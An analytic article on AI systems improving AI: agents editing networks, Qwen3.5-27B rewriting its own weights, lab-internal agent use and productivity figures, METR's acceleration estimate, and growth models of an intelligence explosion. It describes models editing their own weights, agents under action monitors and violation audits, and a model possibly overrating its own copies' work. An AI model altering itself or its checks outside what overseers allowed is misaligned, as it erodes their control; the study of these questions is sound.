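Opus 5.5 averages 0.535 over the five tracks. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.568 on the 38 tasks it attempted, and Opus scored 0.546 on the same tasks. Both are good at reading small networks and writing control policies, and poor at compression. Marasini and colleagues report that agents largely failed to correct a language model's behaviour without damaging its other abilities, though the repair scores look moderate. Four tasks require repairing reasoning loops like the one in Qwen. Opus scored above zero on three of them and Sonnet 5.5 on one. The other two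 models that attempted them didn't score above zero on any, and GPT-6.1-sol didn't attempt them.

The difference between 0.568 and 0.546 is too small to rank the two models, because GPT-6.1-sol had only one run per task and Opus usually had two. The benchmark also gives zero to any run that its automatic audit flags for a possible violation, and no person had reviewed those runs. The audit flagged 7 of GPT-6.1-sol's 38 runs and 11 of Opus's 77, so both scores could rise if a review clears any of them. The audit raised no false alarms in 90 scripted honest trials, but real agents write more varied code than a script.

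An edit can remove an obstacle that hides a skill, as in Qwen's case, but it can't easily add knowledge the network never learned. Telling possible edits from impossible ones matters for building a better model this way, but the three Claude models scored about 0.5 on this task, roughly what guessing would give.

### A model edits itself

In all these tests the editor worked on a different network. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B access to its own. The paper, dated 19 November, is the most direct published test of whether a model can use such access to improve itself. Each session has five steps:

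1. Diagnosis. The software has the model answer 256 practice problems in mathematics and gives it the graded answers. In one session with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 80.5% of the answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but too long.
2. Reading hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next for each token. The model requests these for some answers that finished and some that didn't, and calculates the average difference between the two groups.
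3. Edit. The model writes Python code that changes some of the weights, often along the direction of that difference.
4. Paired test. The edited and unedited weights answer the same problems with the same random seeds, and the software reports the difference in accuracy.
5. Submission or withdrawal. The model keeps the edit if its tests support it, and otherwise revises it or gives up.

The model is allowed to run the weights up to 20 times and execute code up to 200 times. The software blocks gradients and optimisers. The copy that does the reasoning always runs on the original weights, so a bad edit can't impair its reasoning.

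In this session, edits to layers 56 and 48 mostly made the answers worse. The model then moved to layer 8, compared 20 finished answers with 20 unfinished ones, and applied

$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha \, u u^{\top} W$$

to the two matrices through which that layer writes its output. *W* is the matrix, *u* is the measured direction scaled to length 1, and *α* is the strength, here 0.05. If the old output was *y*, the new output is *y* − *α*(*u*ᵀ*y*)*u*. The number *u*ᵀ*y* is the amount of the output that points along *u*, and the edit removes the fraction *α* of it while leaving everything else alone. For example, if *y* = (10, 4) and *u* = (1, 0), the output becomes (9.5, 4).

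The model submitted this edit after three favourable tests. On 490 held-out problems, with eight answers to each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a difference that is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.038).

### Where the 6.6 points came from

Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. Before the model submits an edit, the software tests it on 256 practice problems that the model can't see, and the model decides again whether to submit it. In the first eight sessions under this procedure, the model withdrew its edit five times and submitted it three times. The edits from sessions 2 and 8 produced clear gains of 4.0 and 6.6 points on the held-out problems. The edit from session 1 gained 0.5 points, which could be chance. Two sessions under an earlier version of the procedure had produced no edit.

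The best edit came in session 8, when the model added 0.5 to a setting called the time-step bias in all 48 Gated DeltaNet layers, without using the formula above. According to the model, this makes the layers' fixed-size state fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. In session 2 the model did use the formula, in layer 63, but with *α* = 5, which reverses the output along *u* and makes it four times as large instead of gently weakening it.

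The last column of this table divides the correct answers by the finished ones:

| Weights | Correct | Ran out of tokens | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 57.2% | 33.6% | 86.1% |
| Session 2 | 61.3% | 28.8% | 86.1% |
| Session 8 | 63.8% | 26.1% | 86.3% |

Essentially the whole gain came from the edited model finishing more often. Accuracy among finished answers hardly changed. Finishing more often is useful because users get more correct answers without a higher limit. But it is the same kind of repair as Astra's on the smaller Qwen model, and it doesn't show that the 27B model became better at mathematics. Fan and colleagues compare the edited weights with the unedited ones, not with simpler remedies such as different sampling settings or a prompt that asks for shorter reasoning.

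They also emphasise that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions. But every session began from the original weights, so the edits don't build on one another. Each submitted edit replaces the previous one, whether or not it is better, so the rise depends on the order of the sessions. If session 8 had come before session 1, accuracy would have risen to 63.8% and then fallen to 57.8%. Three unrelated edits would fall into rising order by chance one time in six.

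The safeguard wouldn't have prevented the drop, because it compares an edit with the original model rather than with the edit already in use. It also didn't rank the edits well. It gave sessions 1 and 8 the same score, a gain of 2.5 points, but their gains in the final evaluation were 0.5 and 6.6. One likely reason is that the safeguard allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, while the final evaluation allowed 16,384.

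### Four nights in a household simulator

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same lead author, does let edits accumulate. In it, a 27B agent carries out tasks in a text-based household, such as taking an alarm clock to a lamp. Between periods of work are what the paper calls nights, when the agent studies its record and may edit its weights. Each night starts with the weights from the end of the previous one.

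The agent kept one edit over four nights. It had found that about a third of its practice steps were wasted because its replies reached the 512-token limit before it chose an action. On the second night it made a small change to one attention layer, and the change still helped on 256 reserved tasks. On held-out tasks, the share of wasted steps fell from 45.9% to 39.5%, and the share of completed tasks rose from 41.6% to 45.2%.

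The paper presents this as recursive self-improvement, but the third and fourth nights added nothing. The result shows that one edit helped and later nights did not undo the improvement. A second edit that improved on the first would be much stronger evidence. The fault was again overlong replies, so nobody has yet shown that the method works on a different kind of weakness in a healthy model.

### Repairing a damaged copy

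The third demonstration, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, involves a different fault, which the researchers created by overwriting eight rows of a matrix in layer 30 with random numbers 200 times as spread out as the original weights. The damaged copy of Qwen3.5-27B solved none of 200 held-out problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values in the copy were corrupt, had to find and repair them.

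The model compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no higher than 162.3 in any other. The model then capped every weight above 15 times its matrix's median, in this matrix and in 19 others that it wrongly suspected. Accuracy rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original model. Fan and colleagues later applied only the change to the damaged matrix, and accuracy reached 55.0%. The model had therefore found the right cause, but its changes to healthy weights lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points.

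The repair also improved accuracy on tasks with images, which the model had not used in its tests. Across six benchmarks, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the original. This makes sense, since one broken matrix had disrupted everything.

The fault was unusually easy to find, though. Noise at 20 or 60 times the normal spread left accuracy about the same, so the researchers used the only strength they had tried that broke the model. Someone who knew nothing about language models could find the same matrix with a short script that looks for extreme values.

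### Why the smaller models failed

The researchers gave the same tasks to the 2B, 4B and 9B models in the Qwen3.5 family. None improved its own weights or repaired its damaged copy.

- The 2B model never edited anything. About 90% of its code failed in the session on its own weights, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights".
- The 4B model made random and speculative changes to as many as 240 parts of the network. In each of its 17 paired tests the edited version solved nothing, but it withdrew the edits only at the end.
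- The 9B model also added random noise, and tested it only on problems that it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't reveal any harm. It submitted the edit, and its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 47.5% to 0%.

In its repair session, the 9B model printed the spread of the damaged matrix, which was about eight times that of any other matrix. That number revealed the fault, but the model didn't follow it up.

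Fan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to rewrite itself emerges with scale. The repair sessions support this, because all four models worked under the same conditions, though each had only one session. The evidence from self-improvement is weaker. With the 16,384-token limit given to all four models, the 27B model also withdrew its edit. It succeeded only after the researchers lowered the limit to 4,096, which allowed more tests in the same time, and they didn't give the smaller models that setting. The smaller models also made basic mistakes in experimenting that would probably have spoiled their work on any network.

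### Would another model do as well?

According to an appendix to the paper, the opening message says that the weights are the model's own and includes one sentence about its architecture. The appendix only paraphrases the message, so the exact sentence isn't public. In Python, the model can also list the name and shape of every weight tensor, load the values, and call a helper function that finds a given layer's output matrices. The names and shapes show the number of layers and most of their sizes, so the model effectively has a large part of its specification, along with its weights and the means to run them.

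This is far more disclosure than a model normally gets, but the researchers didn't vary it. They never withheld the sentence or replaced it with a false one. Removing only the sentence would probably change little, because the model would still have the shapes. The experiment therefore measures what the model can do with full access, not how much each piece of information contributed.

It also can't show whether it mattered that the weights were the model's own. In every session, Qwen3.5-27B edited either its own weights or those of a damaged copy of itself. No other model tried to edit it with the same tools, and it did not try to edit another model of similar size.

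An equally able outsider would probably do about as well. During the session, the model receives its hidden states only as numbers in a file, as another model would. Astra found and fixed a similar fault in a Qwen model with which it shares no weights. The edit from session 8 adds the same number to one setting throughout the network, so even a simple search over such settings might find it. However, models trained to explain internal activity did better on networks that resembled them. Qwen3.5-27B had no such training, but it could still have a small advantage of that kind.

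The missing comparison would be feasible. Suppose a model's own sessions produce a significant gain a quarter of the time, as two of the eight did, and another editor's sessions do so half the time. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 58 sessions per editor. At three hours each, the sessions for both editors would take roughly 350 hours, plus the time to evaluate the edits.

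## What models contribute inside the companies that build them

Agents inside AI companies mostly write code, run experiments and find out why systems failed. They work in private codebases, so they can read parts of the design of current models and planned successors.

### What the agents can see

Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, and found that an obscure debugging flag triggered the crash. It had a confirmed fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days.

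Claude also writes code for Anthropic's main codebase, where an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for defects before they are merged. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that write research and infrastructure code, monitor training runs and troubleshoot the company's research systems.

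Even a skilled agent can't do some of this work without private information. Claude couldn't have traced the crash to a setting it couldn't inspect. At OpenAI, researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting. Public text doesn't cover how to repair OpenAI's internal tools, so access to those tools must account for part of the benefit. But an engineer or another company's model would need the same access to do the same work.

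Neither company has said publicly which parts of its code the agents cannot access, whether they can search an organised record of failed experiments, or whether an agent can load its own weights. An agent can probably learn more from the code about the next model than about itself, because developers keep changing the code after they finish training a model.

No company has published a comparison of the same agents with and without this access. Past results can't replace such a comparison, because the models' access and skill increased together. Engineers at Anthropic used to copy short pieces of code out of a chatbot. In February 2025, the company launched a research preview of Claude Code, which could edit files and, before long, run code by itself. The models also became much more capable over the same period, so Anthropic's records show only the combined saving, *C*₀ − *C*₂.

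### Code and self-estimates

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before Claude Code. The company's leaders have also put the figure at 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably too low as a share of lines, because Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other software generated. But if engineers ask for more code because it has become easier to produce, Claude's share rises even when the additional code achieves little.

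In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the additional code was for work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that together cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the interface through which customers' programs use its models. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were meaningful help, but they improved a service for customers rather than the training of a successor.

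The quality of Claude's code is harder to judge than the quantity. Many of Anthropic's staff thought the code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by the middle of 2026, but they didn't all agree. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The mix of tasks changes from month to month, so part of the rise could come from engineers learning which tasks to hand over.

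Anthropic also polled 130 of its researchers in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that with Claude Mythos Preview they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. Anthropic found this estimate plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Even skilled developers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and were much weaker than today's, so the trial provides little evidence about the speed-up in 2026.

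METR (2026) cited this difficulty in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, which relied on a survey of how staff use the models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk. It also cited the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

Staff's own estimates have risen further since then. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI. That was double their estimate a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The answers came from informal Slack polls, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's reasons were that people answered with little effort and that a gain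 for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

### Can Claude choose a better next step?

Writing code quickly is less valuable if the researcher has chosen the wrong experiment. Anthropic tested how well various Claude models choose the next step in research, using 129 moments from real Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026. In each, a researcher was working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and took what turned out to be a detour. The company showed the models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

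Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have made a better decision. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

How a model would do in ordinary work depends on how often researchers go wrong. If *f* is the share of decisions that resemble the first set, and the rest resemble the second, then

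$$\text{share of decisions the model wins} = 0.64f + 0.20(1 - f)$$

A model would win more than half of all decisions only if more than 68% of researchers' decisions were detours. If a quarter were detours, it would win 31%. This calculation is rough, because the 20% figure is for the models in general and many decisions must fall between the two sets. It still suggests that Anthropic would have done worse if Mythos Preview had made every decision instead of its researchers. The model is better suited to giving a second opinion when a session seems stuck.

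Every model in the test saw the same record of each session, so the rise from 51% to 64% can't come from showing the later model more of Anthropic's work. The later model was probably better at research, unless its training had included more of the company's internal material. Anthropic could measure how much disclosure helps by removing the private documents and earlier results from some of these records and seeing how far the models' scores fell.

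### The weak-to-strong project

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents chose and ran every experiment themselves. The agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an AI safety problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The problem matters because people may eventually have to supervise models more capable than they are, and researchers can study this by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor.

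The score has a natural floor and ceiling. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The result is the share of the gap between them that a training method recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the answers right and the ceiling is 80%. A method that recovers 23% of the gap brings the strong model to 64.6%, and one that recovers 97% brings it to 79.4%.

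Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents, which worked in parallel and shared their findings, recovered 97% in 800 agent-hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour. At 40 hours a week each, the researchers had about 80 hours between them, a tenth of what the agents had. Anthropic doesn't report how much the researchers would have recovered with more time.

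The method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Agents that tune small language models face the same difficulty, and in both cases they could test a very large number of ideas against an automatic score. People had also picked the problem and written the scoring rules, which removed one of the hardest parts of research. Within those limits, the agents did far more than tune settings. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and built on each other's results. At $18,000 per project, a company could afford to run many at once.

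Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the agents used information about their own design. They studied how to train other models, and any capable model with the same tools and scoring program could have attempted that work.

### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic introduced a broader measure in September 2026, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress:

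| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, without AI |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI does everything, from finding the problem to putting the solution into use |

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher, and no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

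Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges both the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A model might overrate work done by another copy of itself. That bias should affect the February and August figures about equally, so the increase is more trustworthy than either figure alone, provided that Anthropic used the same rating model and the same kinds of records both times.

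The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Suppose the percentages are shares of staff time. If the 26% that Claude leads took people no time and everything else took as long as before, staff would finish the same work 1.35 times as fast. If the 64% or so at the "collaborates" level also went twice as fast, they would finish it 2.4 times as fast. Both results are consistent with the same index score, and neither includes the time people spend on supervision.

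### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI published its own measurements in the same month and claimed to have built an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent running time for each eight hours that a person works. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that watches a training run overnight adds many hours to the total but may have very little to do, and monitoring runs is one of the uses that have grown most noticeably.

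OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work and measured each type's share in tokens. In August, writing code was still a large part of the output, but technical help and monitoring had grown, while high-level planning remained a minimal share. That small share is weak evidence that the agents contributed little to planning, because a decision to cancel an experiment takes one sentence, while the experiment's code may run to thousands of lines.

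The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company points out that its computing capacity had also grown, which would allow more experiments even if agents contributed nothing.

The most useful figures concern real tasks that researchers gave to agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. It reports that success rates generally rose between January and July. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Neither reading is easy to confirm, because the classifier left out tasks whose outcome was unclear and researchers were delegating harder work as the year went on.

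More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI doesn't report what people did when they intervened, though that information would help show what the agents lacked. Better records and wider access would make the agents more independent if researchers mostly supplied facts about internal systems, but would help much less if researchers mostly corrected the agents' poor judgement.

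Agents have also had trouble with research outside the companies. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers from their training text. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models may do better, but these results fit both companies' reports that agents can do the engineering for a research project well before they can be trusted with its conclusions.

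### Whether Anthropic makes faster progress overall

If agents speed up research, a company's models should improve faster than they used to. For most of 2026, there was reason to doubt that the effect was large. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to greatly accelerate progress.

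In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. In September, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the card's estimate as a factor of at least 1.5.

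METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, gave the first detailed outside estimate. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined internal data on staff, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them.

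Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier figure in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

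According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Benchmarks consist mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so real improvement may be smaller than the scores suggest.

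A faster pace could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. If the old pace was 1 and the present pace is 2, that estimate means AI use adds 0.8 and the pace without it would be 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 ÷ 1.2). Using METR's lower and upper figures of 1.3 and 3 for the present pace, and the same 80%, gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.1.

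These gains are much smaller than the ones that staff report for themselves:

| Measure at Anthropic | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 2024 | 8 times as much |
| Researchers' estimate of their output, March 2026 | Work without AI | 4 times as much |
| Staff estimate of their productivity, October 2026 | Work without AI | About 12 times as much |
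| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | Growth before October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast |

Part of the difference arises because staff compare their work with having no AI, while METR compares the present pace with a period when engineers already had AI. Exaggeration probably explains some of the rest. But even if the self-estimates were accurate, Amdahl's law would limit the company's overall speedup, because a researcher who writes code twelve times as fast still has to wait for training runs and compete with colleagues for chips. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

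People told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assistance, not from agents' fully autonomous research, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, broadly agreed. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

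Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the decision, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR had seen past data on the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods, records crediting progress to particular staff members, and internal documents on research that agents did autonomously. This kind of material could show which improvements began with Claude and what private information Claude needed to make them. The public findings don't separate the effect of the models' skill from the effect of their access to Anthropic's code and records.

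## Whether each improvement speeds up the next

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising. Agents may have doubled the speed of research once, in which case progress would continue at the new pace. Recursive self-improvement requires each improved model to also be better at building the next one, so that each round of work goes faster or further than the last.

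A system can get better at its task without getting better at improving itself. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba system that practises legal work and stores what it learns as instructions, skills and notes, while its model and harness stay fixed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, its pass rate on held-out tasks rose from 30% to 55%. The researchers call this recursive self-improvement, but the pass rate measures how well the system does legal work, not how well it learns. For example, an assistant that has learned one firm's files may be no better at learning another firm's files.

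### Testing the builder

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined how researchers support claims of recursive self-improvement. They found 90 papers up to October 2026 that mention recursive self-improvement in the title or abstract and apply the label to the researchers' own system. In 26 of these, the researchers claimed that the part of the system that proposes changes had become better. Only 4 of the 26 papers included the comparison needed to show this.

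That comparison gives an early improver and a later one the same starting system and the same budget, then tests the systems they produce. Using the same starting system matters because some systems are easier to improve than others. Suppose any improver would add 10 points to system A and 80 to system B. If the early improver worked on A and the later one on B, the later one would seem far better, although the two are equally good. A better improver could also seem worse, because it may add fewer points if its starting system is already close to a perfect score.

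Three of the four comparisons favoured the later improver, and the fourth had mixed results. One of the three, MetaRSI, tested two improvers on separate copies of the same system. The original improver added 4.9 points, and the updated one added 7.2. This is good evidence that the updated improver is better, but it covers a single step. To show that the gains compound, a third improver would have to beat the second by more than the second beat the first.

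Another of the four seems to be the system described in *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which uses Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The model designed ways for several copies of itself to divide up a research task, carried them out and judged the results. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the transcripts it had ranked highest. These transcripts only showed the model solving tasks, but it also became quicker at finding good divisions of work, and its accuracy as a judge rose from 73% to 93%.

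Chen and colleagues also found that only 22% of the 90 studies ran the whole improvement process more than once and tested each result independently. In a single run, luck alone can produce an apparent gain. If a system tries 99 worthless changes and keeps the one that scores best on a noisy test, the apparent gain averages 2.5 times the typical noise in a score. An AI assistant did most of the classification for the audit, and a human check of a random sample suggests that it overrated how well the studies had tested their final systems. A separate coder checked the comparisons of improvers, so the 4 in 26 figure is more reliable.

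### Keeping the original improver

Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues released the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It uses tests where Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required proofs. A coding agent edits its own harness, while its language model stays the same. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and stores it in an archive. It then picks versions from the archive as starting points for later ones. The agent's score on tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%.

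Editing an agent is a programming task, so a better programmer might also make better edits. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a control run in which the improver stayed fixed, and that run did worse than the full system. Chen and colleagues point out that this test differs slightly from one in which the improvers start from the same system. The two runs produce different systems along the way, so the comparison shows whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run, but not whether the last improver would beat the first on the same system.

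In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) ran a similar control on an agent adapted from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their agent never sees benchmark scores during the search. It reads records of earlier editing sessions, including failed actions and code changes, and fixes whatever hindered those sessions. For each of two model families, they ran two lines of agents for ten generations. In the control line, the original agent made every edit, though its edits still accumulated.

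| Mean success on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Ten generations, original improver throughout | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| Ten generations, each new agent becomes the improver | 76.2% | 86.7% |

Keeping the original improver lowered mean success by 1.7 points with GPT (before rounding) and 2.9 points with DeepSeek. Each mean covers 240 attempts, so these differences amount to only 4 and 7 solved tasks. One of the two GPT lines did slightly better with the original improver. But the total gains were also small. With DeepSeek, success rose by 5.0 points when the improver could change and 2.1 points when it couldn't, so if the difference is real, more than half of the gain came from letting the improver change.

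The study can't settle whether the difference is real, because Yang and colleagues ran only one search for each condition. They leave it to later work to find out how consistently the gains appear. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is also poorly suited to measuring small differences. Epoch AI rated it as flawed in September 2026, and an earlier OpenAI audit found that some of its tests reject correct solutions. The agents gained more on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, where one GPT line rose from 43.8% to 55.1%, but the researchers didn't run the control there.

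Some of the changes helped only with building. The GPT agents wrote a tool for reading records of earlier edits and improved it over several generations, but never used it on any of the 269 benchmark tasks. Such a tool doesn't raise the score on a product test, even if it makes the next edit better.

### A simple model of growth

Even if a better language model speeds up the research that produces its successor, progress could still slow down, because the remaining improvements may be harder to find. Economists describe the balance between these two effects with a simple model.

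Let *A* be software quality, measured by how much a developer can get out of a fixed number of chips, and let *R* be all the research effort so far. Then

$$A = R^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = kA$$

In the first equation, quality grows as a power of total effort. In the second, AI does the research, so the effort added per unit of time is proportional to quality. The constant *k* sets the speed, and *r* measures the return to research.

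To double *A*, the researchers have to multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of quality therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. But the research now goes twice as fast, so the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research as the one before, and therefore 1.35 times as long. If *r* is 1.2, it takes 1.78 times as much research and only 0.89 times as long. At *r* = 1 the extra difficulty and the extra speed cancel exactly, and so this value divides acceleration from fading. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go as follows:

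| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 years | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 years | 0.35 years | 6.3 years |

With *r* = 0.7, the software still improves without limit, but more and more slowly. With *r* = 1.2, the model predicts infinitely many doublings within about nine years. This is impossible because no software can extract unlimited work from a fixed set of chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore account for how far software is from its limits, and also for the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research.

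In the growth model, progress would slow down if *r* were below 1, even if machines did all the research. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves out this possibility.

### When research needs chips as well as ideas

The model so far has only one input, but AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. If the number of chips stays fixed, a thousand extra agents may spend most of their time waiting. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, represent useful research effort *F* as a combination of computing power for research, *K*, and research labour, *L*:

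$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here *γ* is the weight of computing power, and *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour can replace it. More labour can replace chips if, for example, careful design makes some experiments unnecessary. The next table holds the chips fixed, gives both inputs equal weight, and shows how much useful research grows as labour grows:

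| *σ* | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the research | 2.0 times | 2 times at most |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

The condition for acceleration therefore depends on the elasticity. If *σ* is above 1, the condition is still *r* > 1. If *σ* is 1, it becomes *r*(1 − *γ*) > 1, so with equal weights *r* would have to exceed 2. If *σ* is below 1, the chips cap the research effort. Growth could then explode only if better software made new ideas so much easier to find that a fixed team of human researchers would cause the explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

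They estimated *σ* from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, which means that labour and computing power easily replace each other. Because larger models need larger experiments, they then repeated the estimate using the number of experiments near the size of the leading models that a company could afford, and got −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

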